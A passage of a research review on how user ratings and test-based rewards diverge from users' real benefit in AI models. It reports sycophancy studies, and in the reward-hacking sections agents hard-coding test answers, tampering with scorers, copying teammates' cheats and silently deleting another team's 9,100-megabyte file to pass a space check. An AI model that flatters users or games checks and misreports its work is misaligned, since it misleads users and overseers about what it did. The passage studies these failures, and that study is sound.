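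The memo does not show how much weight OpenAI gave to user signals in later models. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the company has said it took account of feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o's warmth when developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI also now lets users adjust the tone. This setting serves people who want warmth without imposing it on everyone, but someone who chooses a friendly tone may not realise that the advice could change with it.

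### How users rate conversations that may mislead them

Few figures are public on how users rated the troubling conversations in the ChatGPT episode. Anthropic later published an analysis of such ratings for its own assistant, Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that could disempower a user, that is, leave them with less accurate beliefs, with value judgements that are not really their own, or with actions that conflict with their values. In Anthropic's example, someone is deciding whether to quit a job, and Claude might mislead them about their suitability for other work or lead them to put salary ahead of the creative fulfilment they care about more.

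The researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 without reading them. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model graded the rest from "none" to "severe" for their potential to disempower the user. The grades cover only potential because the researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what a user valued or did next. To study user ratings, they applied the same grading to a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

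| Type of distortion | Severe example | Rate of severe cases | Share of thumbs-up, moderate or severe potential | Share of thumbs-up, signs that distortion occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | Claude confirms a delusion | 1 in 1,300 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgement | User relies on Claude for moral verdicts | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Below average |
| Action | User hands over many personal decisions | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Below average |

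About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential, compared with fewer than 1% of those about software. The most common way Claude could distort a user's beliefs was by validating what the user already thought.

The rates of severe cases are rough estimates, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating them as precise. More than 95% of the model's grades fell within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A grader that rated every conversation "mild" would miss by more than one level only on the severe ones. Because severe cases are rare, even a small error rate can also distort the estimates. If the model wrongly marked just 1 in 2,000 ordinary conversations as severe for reality distortion, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the reported cases.

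Conversations with each of the three kinds of potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings, and the pattern held across subjects. A developer who trained on those ratings could therefore reward the behaviour. But the comparison does not show that users liked the distortion. Several of the grades depend on repeated behaviour, such as regularly asking Claude what to do, and people who dislike an assistant's replies may leave before they reach that point. The conversations that lasted long enough to receive a high grade may have pleased users for other reasons.

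In the last column of the table, users seem to change their minds once they have acted, partly because of how the researchers identified cases involving value judgements and actions. They often recognised these cases by expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me" after sending a message that Claude had drafted, and people who express regret are unlikely to give a thumbs-up.

That explanation does not apply to the result for reality distortion, which is more troubling. Users who had adopted false beliefs, and in some cases acted on them, still gave the conversations good ratings. In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, ratings fell once people learned that a product was wrong for them. A user who never discovers the mistake has no reason to lower the rating, so collecting it a year later would not help.

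Sharma and colleagues also tested whether one of Anthropic's reward models shared this apparent preference. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used the reward model to pick the best. Selecting more strongly for the reward model's score barely changed the share of disempowering replies. This reward model, which Anthropic had trained for honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, therefore neither favoured nor discouraged such replies. The model that classified the replies did so inconsistently, which could have hidden a small effect.

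In the rated conversations, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Part of the rise could come from a change in which conversations people rate. Suppose 4 of every 100 rated conversations are disempowering and 40 are complaints about simple failures. If a better model halves the complaints, the disempowering share rises from 4% to 5% (4 of 80), even though disempowering conversations are no more common.

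### Finding out what users would have chosen

Researchers can use conversation logs to measure how often a pattern appears and in which subjects, and to find problems that nobody thought to test for. A high rating for a harmful conversation also shows that users do not reliably mark such conversations down. But logs contain only the reply that the user received. Without random assignment or another credible comparison, researchers cannot tell from them how the same person would have rated a different reply or acted after reading it.

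Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, came closer to such a comparison on Twitter. In February 2023, for each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about all the tweets in random order. Since each person judged both sets, differences between people could not explain the results. The table gives the difference between the engagement-ranked tweets and the most recent ones, in standard deviations.

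| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about those opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

In Twitter's own experiments, the ranking had made people spend more time on the platform. Yet users said they valued the posts it selected only slightly more overall, and they valued the political posts it selected less.

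Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline from the tweets that each person said they wanted. It contained less anger and hostility than the engagement ranking, but mainly because it left out attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common, and fewer tweets came from political opponents. The timeline drew on only about twenty tweets per person, half of them chosen by the engagement ranking, so a platform with a larger pool might do better.

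The audit measured reactions to single tweets, not lasting changes in people's lives. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of ranking on political hostility over periods of up to three months.

A developer could audit an assistant in a similar way. The developer would show the user who is thinking of resigning two replies and ask which one the user prefers. One reply would be chosen because it is likely to bring the user back, the other without regard to engagement. The answer would show whether choosing replies for engagement had led the assistant away from what the user wants. But the user might prefer the reply that agrees with the plan to resign, just as Twitter users asked for tweets that spared their own side.

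## Task completion checked against quality, time saved and learning

OpenAI's April update did well in its launch tests partly because training and testing both measured whether people liked the replies. Task completion doesn't depend on that, since a program passes or fails its tests whether or not the assistant compliments the user. The check usually costs little, takes seconds or minutes, and gives nearly the same result each time, so it is reliable. But a passed test does not show that the work is good, that the assistant saved the user any time, or that the user could do the work alone next time, even though these strengths make completion look like the safest of the measures used in training.

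### How a test becomes a reward

To train a model on coding tasks, a developer takes a problem such as a bug report, puts a copy of the software in an isolated environment, and lets the model edit the files. The developer's system then runs a set of tests. In the simplest scheme the reward *r* is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and a common method scores each attempt against the average of the group:

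$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j$$

Training makes the steps in an attempt more likely if its *A* is positive and less likely if its *A* is negative. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so *A* is +0.75 for each passing attempt and −0.25 for each failing one.

Suppose one of the two passing attempts fixed the bug, while the other only hard-coded the expected answer for the numbers used in the test. Both get +0.75. If all eight attempts pass, each gets zero, so training doesn't favour the programs that are easiest to read or maintain.

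Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI found that tests taken from open-source projects are sometimes too strict, because programmers wrote them to check one particular change rather than every acceptable solution. Training on such tests penalises a model for writing a sound program that differs from the original programmer's. Finding out whether tests more often reject good work or accept bad work requires comparing their results with those of a better judge of code.

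### Code that passes and code that maintainers would accept

The maintainers of an open-source project are well placed to judge the quality of code, because they decide which of contributors' proposed changes, called pull requests, to merge into the project. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, asked four maintainers from three projects to review 296 pull requests written by five AI models. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems with automatic tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written the code.

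Of the 296 pull requests, 265 had passed the tests. METR estimates that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing ones, even after allowing for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. To measure that inconsistency, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. The adjusted acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test score, compared with 35 points without the adjustment.

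The maintainers also reviewed 31 attempts that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem on which the tests had rejected a valid fix. SWE-bench Verified already leaves out many overly strict tests, so the tests in other benchmarks may reject valid fixes more often.

The maintainers rejected some code because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests did not cover. They rejected other code because it broke parts of the software or did not fix the reported problem, so in those cases the tests had not correctly measured even whether the code worked.

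The comparison disadvantages the models because each had one attempt, whereas human contributors normally revise their code after a reviewer's comments. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. An earlier METR comparison tested one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 18 much larger tasks. The model's code passed the tests on 38% of them, but METR's reviewers judged none of the passing code they examined ready to merge. The newest model in the larger study, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, is more than a year old, and its successors may write code that maintainers like better.

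If training on tests raised test scores more than quality, the gap between them should widen with each new model. METR found slight signs of this. Acceptance rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference shrank to 4 points, with a standard error of 12, when METR included only models that were the best available when released. The study therefore shows a clear gap between test scores and acceptance but does not establish whether it is growing.

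### Passing without doing the task

A model can also pass by exploiting the check, which is a form of reward hacking. Wen and colleagues produced a mild version of this by rewarding a model for passing two simple tests. Agents that can run commands and search files have more ways to do it. NIST, the American standards agency, describes agents that solved evaluation tasks, including some in SWE-bench Verified, using information the designers had not meant them to have.

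The rate at which agents cheat to complete tasks varies widely between models. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the highest figure, 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

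Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. Faisal describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and reported nothing, but a check on free space would have recorded a success.

Some of the most capable models cheat least, which suggests that agents can be trained without heavy cheating. The results do not show which training choices made the difference, because Gray Swan tested finished models. The average over 25 scenarios also hides which scenarios a model cheats in, which a company planning to use the model would want to know. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the rest would score 4%, as would a model that cheated 4% of the time in every scenario.

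Cheating rates also need validating. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, points out that researchers usually rely on people or language models to spot cheating, and that both can be unreliable. The benchmark instead plants known loopholes in the tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This makes the count more dependable, but it covers only the planted loopholes.

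The rate of cheating also depends on whether agents see a teammate's cheat accepted or rejected. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. When the instructions stated that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Of the agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated.

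Part of the first figure may reflect how agents interpreted the instructions, since an agent told that work is accepted if it passes could think that passing is all it has to do. That cannot explain why agents cheated more when they saw a teammate cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A passed test is therefore weaker evidence that the work is finished when the agent has seen another agent get round the test, and a validity study of agents working alone would miss this.

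### Did it save time?

Even when the code is good, the user may have spent longer explaining the task, waiting, and correcting the result than it would have taken to write the code by hand. Completion scores don't measure whether the assistant saved time, and people are poor judges of this.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR with 16 developers who knew their projects well. The developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI was allowed on each one. The developers expected AI to cut completion time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

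If these developers had rated their tools on time saved, they would have mistakenly given them high ratings. They may have had other good reasons for liking the tools, such as finding the work less tiring, but the trial did not test that.

The slowdown in the first trial does not describe current tools. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 newcomers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both results are consistent with AI having no effect.

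METR considers even these figures unreliable, and they probably understate the benefit. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 by hand. Other developers declined to take part at all. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged participation. It concludes that developers were probably getting more speed from AI by early 2026 than a year before, but that the trial gives only very weak evidence of how much.

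Even an accurate figure for time saved can mislead, because people choose different work once some of it becomes cheap. METR (2026) illustrates this with a programmer who works eight hours a day and divides them equally between documents and pull requests. Each takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request and leaves documents as they were, so the programmer goes from four of each to four documents and eight pull requests. The gain depends on the question:

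| Question | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster could the programmer do the old day's work? | 8 hours ÷ 6 hours | 33% |
| How much more valuable is the new day's work? | √(4 × 8) ÷ √(4 × 4) | 41% |
| How long would the new day's work have taken without AI? | 12 hours ÷ 8 hours | 50% |

The middle row assumes that value is the square root of documents times pull requests, so each extra pull request adds less value if the number of documents does not keep up. Counting finished tasks also gives 50%, since 12 is 50% more than 8. Completion counts thus overstate the benefit even when every task is real and well done. If AI made pull requests five times faster instead of twice as fast, starting from five hours on each kind of task, the three figures would be further apart, at 67%, 124% and 200%.

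People report a similar gap in their own work. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, the median respondent said AI had made them three times as fast. The survey also asked in three different ways how much AI had increased the value of their work, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times. These are volunteers' opinions, and the 2025 trial showed people misjudging how much AI speeds them up by about 40 percentage points. METR's staff, who knew about that trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey.

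### More code and more useful software

Company records avoid the problem of faulty memory. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief had announced that they should use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. Ten months later, the developers had roughly met the target, and the share of changes later reverted (undone) had not risen.

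| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Lines changed in the median pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests that any person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

He et al. found little sign that developers gamed the public target, for example by splitting one change into three. Pull requests got larger, and output hardly changed when the target was announced. Output rose when each developer started using AI, and kept rising with use. Comparing developers with coworkers in the same month, He et al. attribute a 1.46-fold increase to AI, but treat even this estimate as uncertain because developers chose when to adopt the tools.

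The flat revert rate suggests that outright breakage did not become more common, but it does not show that quality held up in general. Somebody has to notice a fault before undoing a change, and people were examining the code less closely. Clumsy code that works may stay in place for years, even if METR's maintainers would have objected to it immediately. Bug fixes also grew faster than other work, by a factor of 2.6, and He and colleagues could not tell whether the bugs were old or new. They say that their checks do not show what the added code was worth.

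Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked the effect of AI tools from writing code to releasing software. They matched more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Developers who used every kind of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, recorded 180% more commits, the small sets of changes that programmers make as they build software. They worked on only 50% more projects and put out only 30% more releases, the packaged versions that people use.

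Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage by bottlenecks. A release needs code, but it also needs people to review the code and decide what to ship, and AI had not speeded up those steps as much. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, which means that more of one makes up poorly for a lack of the other. A simplified version of their model, with code *C* and human effort *H* given equal weight, shows how strong that constraint is:

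$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}C^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

The exponent −3 is 1 − 1/0.25. If code *C* and human effort *H* both start at 1, output *Y* is also 1. Tripling the code raises output to 1.24, but even unlimited code would raise it only to 1.26, because human effort limits output. A reward for finished code would keep rising even after extra code had stopped adding much to output.

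Even released software may go unused. Demirer and colleagues counted new programs in four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new programs rose in most of them from mid-2025, but total use of programs in their first three months did not rise in any. The additional programs may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. The marketplaces also exclude software that companies write for themselves and software sold to large organisations. The company in He's study sells its software to other businesses, so these counts may be a poor guide to its output. The evidence shows that each measure closer to a user's benefit has risen less than the one before it, but it does not show that the extra code is worthless.

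### Practice scores and exam scores

Checking the finished work cannot show whether someone who used an assistant to study has learned anything. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested for learning among nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In four maths sessions, pupils practised with their notes and textbook alone, with an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4, or with a tutor version of it. The tutor version was instructed to give hints instead of answers, and teachers had supplied it with the solution to each problem and common mistakes. All the pupils then sat an exam without AI.

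| Help during practice | Practice score, compared with no AI | Exam score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | +48% | −17% |
| Tutor version | +127% | No significant difference |

A developer who rewarded correct practice answers would rank both versions above having no assistant. In the exam, however, pupils who had used the ordinary chat did worse than those who had no assistant, and pupils who had used the tutor did about the same. Satisfaction ratings would have been similarly misleading, because pupils with the ordinary chat did not think they had learned less, and those with the tutor thought they had done better in the exam than they had.

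The ordinary chat often got the problems wrong, while the tutor had the answers, so the two versions differed in accuracy as well as style. Comparing them therefore doesn't show how much of the harm came from handing over answers. Wrong answers alone are an unlikely explanation, though, because pupils who used the ordinary chat still did much better during practice than pupils without AI. A newer model would make fewer errors, and copying from it would be even easier.

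*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment in which 52 mostly junior programmers worked on two tasks using a code library that was new to them. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. The group that had used AI averaged 50%, and the other group averaged 67%. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. On average, they learned less about the library and saved almost no time.

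Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Those who delegated the coding to it finished fastest and scored badly. Those who asked it to explain ideas, or who had it write code and then questioned it until they understood, scored about as well as people working alone. Each group was small, and participants chose their own approach, so the more curious programmers may have learned more whatever they did. In a statement quoted in Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time*, Shen concluded that people should use AI to deepen mental effort rather than avoid it.

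Both experiments measured learning soon after a short period of use. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) cite a year-long study of cancer specialists, who already had the skill, in which early productivity gains came with a gradual loss of expertise. They argue that neither task completion nor user satisfaction sufficiently measures whether an assistant supports people's thinking over the long term.

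### Tutoring that worked

Help from an assistant need not reduce learning. Denton and colleagues note that computer tutors improved learning long before generative AI, and that newer systems can do so with careful design. *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared a purpose-built tutor with good teaching rather than with no help. In a Harvard physics course, 194 students learned one topic from the tutor at home and another in a class built around group exercises. Their scores rose more than twice as much with the tutor, typically in less time. The tutor took students through problems one step at a time and worked from solutions that the teachers had written. Students took the test straight after each lesson, so the study did not measure how much they remembered later.

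*Tutor CoPilot* (2024) describes a trial with 900 human tutors and 1,800 schoolchildren, in which an AI suggested to some of the tutors what they might say next. Pupils whose tutors had the AI were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic than pupils whose tutors did not, and the difference was 9 points for lower-rated tutors. Tutors with the AI also asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers.

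The successful designs all keep the learner working on the problem for longer than necessary. A reward for completion, especially quick completion, pushes an assistant to shorten that time.

### Getting it done or learning to do it

Giving the user a finished answer can be appropriate. A user who asks for a resignation letter probably wants the letter, not a lesson in writing one. If the same user later asks for help with interview questions, polished answers are of limited use, because the user will have to answer without the assistant. A program could mark both requests as finished once the assistant has produced the text.

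Suppose an assistant can respond to a maths problem with a full solution or a hint. Of the users given the solution, 95% end the session with the right answer, and 40% can solve a similar problem alone a week later. For those given the hint, the figures are 70% and 60%. An accountant who needs the figure for an invoice should get the solution and a pupil with an exam next week should get the hint, but the solution gets the higher completion score in both cases.

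Adding a second term to the reward does not settle the matter. Let the reward be the completion rate plus *w* times the later success rate. The two replies tie when

$$0.95 + 0.40\,w = 0.70 + 0.60\,w, \quad \text{so} \quad w = 1.25$$

With a lower weight the assistant gives everyone the solution, and with a higher one it gives everyone a hint, including the accountant. No single value of *w* serves both people, so the weight has to depend on what the user is trying to do, which is often unclear from the wording of the request.

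The assistant could ask whether the user wants to learn or only wants the work done, or the product could offer a separate study mode. The developer could then score an accountant's conversation by the finished work, and a pupil's by how well the pupil solves a problem unaided some days later. But a pupil with homework due in an hour may choose the quick answer and regret it at the exam. A teacher or parent might choose differently for the pupil, and an adult may reasonably object to an assistant that insists on teaching.

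People who only want the work done may also need more skill than they think. Denton and colleagues point out that users need expertise to instruct an assistant well and check its output, and that heavy reliance on the assistant may weaken that expertise. In Shen and Tamkin's quiz, the largest gap between the groups was on questions about finding errors in code. A programmer who never learns to find such errors can still get code that passes its tests, but cannot tell which of the passing programs METR's maintainers would have sent back.

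## Trials that follow users: ratings against later wellbeing

Researchers can use a quiz to measure what a programmer learned while working with an assistant, but to find out whether months of advice left someone lonelier or happier, they have to go back to the same person and ask. A direct test of whether ratings diverge from welfare would randomly assign people to two versions of an assistant, record how much they liked each, and measure their wellbeing later. Two of the trials below come close. The other studies measured only liking or only welfare, stopped after one session, or did not assign people at random.

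Most of the effects are fractions of a standard deviation. If scores follow a normal distribution, an effect of 0.1 means that a random person from the group with the higher average scores above a random person from the other group about 53% of the time. For an effect of 0.2, the figure is about 56%.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Sycophantic advice about quarrels earns higher ratings and makes people less willing to apologise. Cheng, Lee and colleagues showed this in two randomised experiments, reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025; published in *Science* in 2026). In the first, 804 people imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, then read an AI reply that either endorsed that person's behaviour or agreed with the Reddit users. In the second, 800 people discussed a past conflict of their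 own with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model over eight rounds. Participants in both experiments answered questions on seven-point scales immediately afterwards.

| Effect of the sycophantic version | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the response's quality | +0.64 | +0.46 |

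Participants also said they trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. The "dependence" in the title refers to these answers, since the study did not observe whether participants returned to the model. A developer choosing between the two versions by quality ratings would have released the sycophantic one.

The experiments measured liking and same-day willingness to repair a relationship, but that willingness is an intention, not a measure of later welfare. It is also an uncertain sign of good advice, because the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts in the second experiment, and participants whose friends had treated them badly may have had little to apologise for. In the first experiment, the comparison reply told people they were wrong, so some of the gap may come from criticism rather than flattery.

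A longer trial dealt with some of these problems. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with an AI had twelve conversations about personal matters over three weeks, and in most of them the user was considering something unwise. The neutral version offered several perspectives without taking sides.

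After each conversation, the group using the sycophantic version rated it as more understanding and more helpful than the neutral group rated theirs. They also felt better and intended more strongly to act on what it said. Yet over the three weeks they were less satisfied with their social lives away from the AI, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale against 5.70 in the neutral group (an effect of 0.20). The two groups did not differ in mood or in time spent with other people.

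This trial measured both liking and a later outcome, and the two moved in opposite directions. The evidence is modest, however. Social satisfaction was an exploratory outcome, though preregistered. The sycophantic and neutral groups did not differ significantly on three of the four main outcomes (feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility and rating oneself above average). The drop in satisfaction was measured against the neutral version, so it does not show that people would have been better off with no AI.

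The drop may partly reflect a change in standards. People in the neutral group felt more understood by other humans than by the AI, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group the gap was 0.13 points, and in the researchers' analysis the smaller gap accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. Friends and partners may have behaved as before while people compared them with an AI that seemed more attentive. Developers can correct for this kind of shift in satisfaction ratings of an assistant. It is harder to dismiss here, because someone who has come to find their friends disappointing has lost something even if the friends have not changed.

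In a separate experiment with 592 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that a single sycophantic conversation made users feel they had already discussed the matter enough (0.26) and expect to work harder to make a friend or relative understand it (0.18). A user who has discussed resigning with an approving assistant may therefore never discuss it with a friend who would have asked whether they had enough savings.

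Letting people choose their assistant's style would not remove the problem. When 500 people tried all three versions without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

### Liking and wanting over a month

In a trial that varied friendliness, by contrast, the version people liked more left them neither better nor worse off. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a version of Llama 3.1 70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to vary how "relationship-seeking" it was, meaning how much it showed a personality, claimed feelings and took a personal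 interest in the user. They randomly assigned each participant to one of five settings, from cold and formal to very warm.

Before and after the month, participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing. The researchers combined the answers into one score for emotional health and one for social health.

| Outcome | Relationship-seeking compared with relationship-avoiding |
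|---|---|
| How engaging (0–100) | +7.4 |
| How likeable (0–100) | +5.4 |
| How helpful (0–100) | +0.2, not significant |
| Sadness when conversations end (0–100) | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future (0–100) | +5.8 |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations (−0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations (−0.02 to 0.10) |

This is the clearest direct test so far of whether ratings diverge from later wellbeing. The intervals are narrow enough to rule out all but very small average effects on wellbeing in either direction. For this trait, liking was a poor guide to wellbeing because wellbeing did not measurably change.

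A developer would have chosen a friendly version after asking users how engaging the model was, but would have had no reason to after asking how helpful it was. The helpfulness rating agreed with the health questionnaires in this trial, but it did not protect against flattery in Ibrahim's trial, where people rated the sycophantic version as more helpful.

The friendly versions were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first conversation but only 4 points more in the twentieth, partly because people came to find the cold ones more engaging. Developers usually collect ratings from first conversations, and in this case those ratings overstated the lasting appeal of friendliness almost threefold. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) also found that opinions shift with use. In that trial, 992 people sought relationship advice from an AI on five consecutive days,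 and how competent, useful and close it seemed depended more on repeated use than on whether it knew personal details about the user. The trial has no measure of later wellbeing comparable to Kirk's.

Participants found the friendly versions less appealing over time but became sadder about parting from them. The sadness rose mainly in the last week, when they were about to lose access. Kirk and colleagues compare this pattern with research on addiction, which distinguishes liking from wanting. If the two do separate, users could keep returning just as often while enjoying the product less and less.

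The researchers classified 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. That figure alone is weak evidence, because 68% of participants came to want the AI more and 41% to like it less, so 28% would show both trends if the two were unrelated. The comparison between randomised groups is more informative. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed this pattern.

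The researchers also randomised the topic. People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed British politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. In a separate study, another 1,506 people had only one conversation. Comparing the two studies suggests that the politics group improved and the emotional group stayed the same, but the researchers did not randomly assign participants between the studies.

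### Advice people follow

Measures of mood and loneliness may not capture what matters most about advice, which is whether people act on it and what happens when they do. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a UK AI Security Institute trial in which 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group discussed hobbies. About 95% answered follow-up questions two to three weeks later.

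By then 75.6% of those who had sought personal advice said they had followed it, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. About 65% of those who had discussed their careers said they had followed the advice. More than 60% of people followed advice with serious consequences, about the same rate as for trivial advice.

The researchers combined questionnaires on mood, depression, anxiety, stress and life satisfaction into one wellbeing score. Right after the conversation, the advice group scored 0.09 points lower than the hobby group, perhaps because its members had been thinking about their problems. At follow-up the difference was −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04). Giving the model access to personal details raised wellbeing at follow-up by 0.05 compared with advice from a model without them, but not above the hobby group's level.

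An average this close to zero can hide effects on a minority. If good advice had raised the scores of 5% of participants by half a point and done nothing for the rest, the average would have risen by 0.025, well inside the interval. Luettgau and colleagues looked for a harmed minority and found that 6–8% of people in every condition had crossed a clinical threshold for depression or anxiety by the follow-up, whatever they had discussed. A general wellbeing score after three weeks would still be a poor measure of the effects of quitting a job, because the harm might take a year to appear.

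The trial also shows a weakness in asking users later whether advice helped. On a five-point scale, people who had followed the advice rated its effect on their feelings about one point higher than people who had not. The difference was just as large for advice about hobbies. Following advice on any topic may make people feel better, or people who follow advice may already be more ready to change their lives. In either case, a developer would learn little from such ratings about whether career advice had been good.

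Luettgau and colleagues recorded both participants' opinions of the advice and their later wellbeing. However, their main comparison is between conversation topics, not between a better-liked assistant and a less-liked one, so it tests only indirectly whether those opinions diverge from later wellbeing. Because every participant talked to a chatbot, the study also cannot show whether talking to one is better than not doing so.

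### What heavy use can and cannot show

Widely reported findings about chatbots and loneliness often come from comparing heavy users with light ones. A four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI shows how different the conclusion can be when researchers assign the treatment. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to a chatbot that used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the AI and problematic use.

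The randomly assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of the four outcomes. People who used the chatbot more did consistently worse, whichever condition they were in, but they chose how much to use it. Lonely people may have talked to the chatbot more, in which case cutting their use would not help them. The four outcomes do not include satisfaction, so the trial does not test whether ratings and welfare diverge.

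The same caution applies to a study by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, first released as the 2025 preprint *The Rise of AI Companions* and published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. For the preprint, they surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with fictional characters, and analysed 4,363 chat sessions donated by 244 participants. According to Stanford University (2026), intense use went with lower wellbeing among people with small social networks, most strongly when companionship was their main reason for using the service. People who confided more in the chatbot also tended to feel worse, whereas confiding in other people usually goes with feeling better. Stanford HAI publicised the published study under the headline *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), but a survey cannot show whether the chatbot use or the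 low wellbeing came first, so "may worsen" goes further than the design allows.

Following people over time helps show which events came first. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed up with Character.AI users after about a year and concluded that sustained AI companionship predicts less contact with people and, through that, lower wellbeing. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants responded again. The researchers corrected for the missing 63%, but such corrections depend on assumptions about who drops out.

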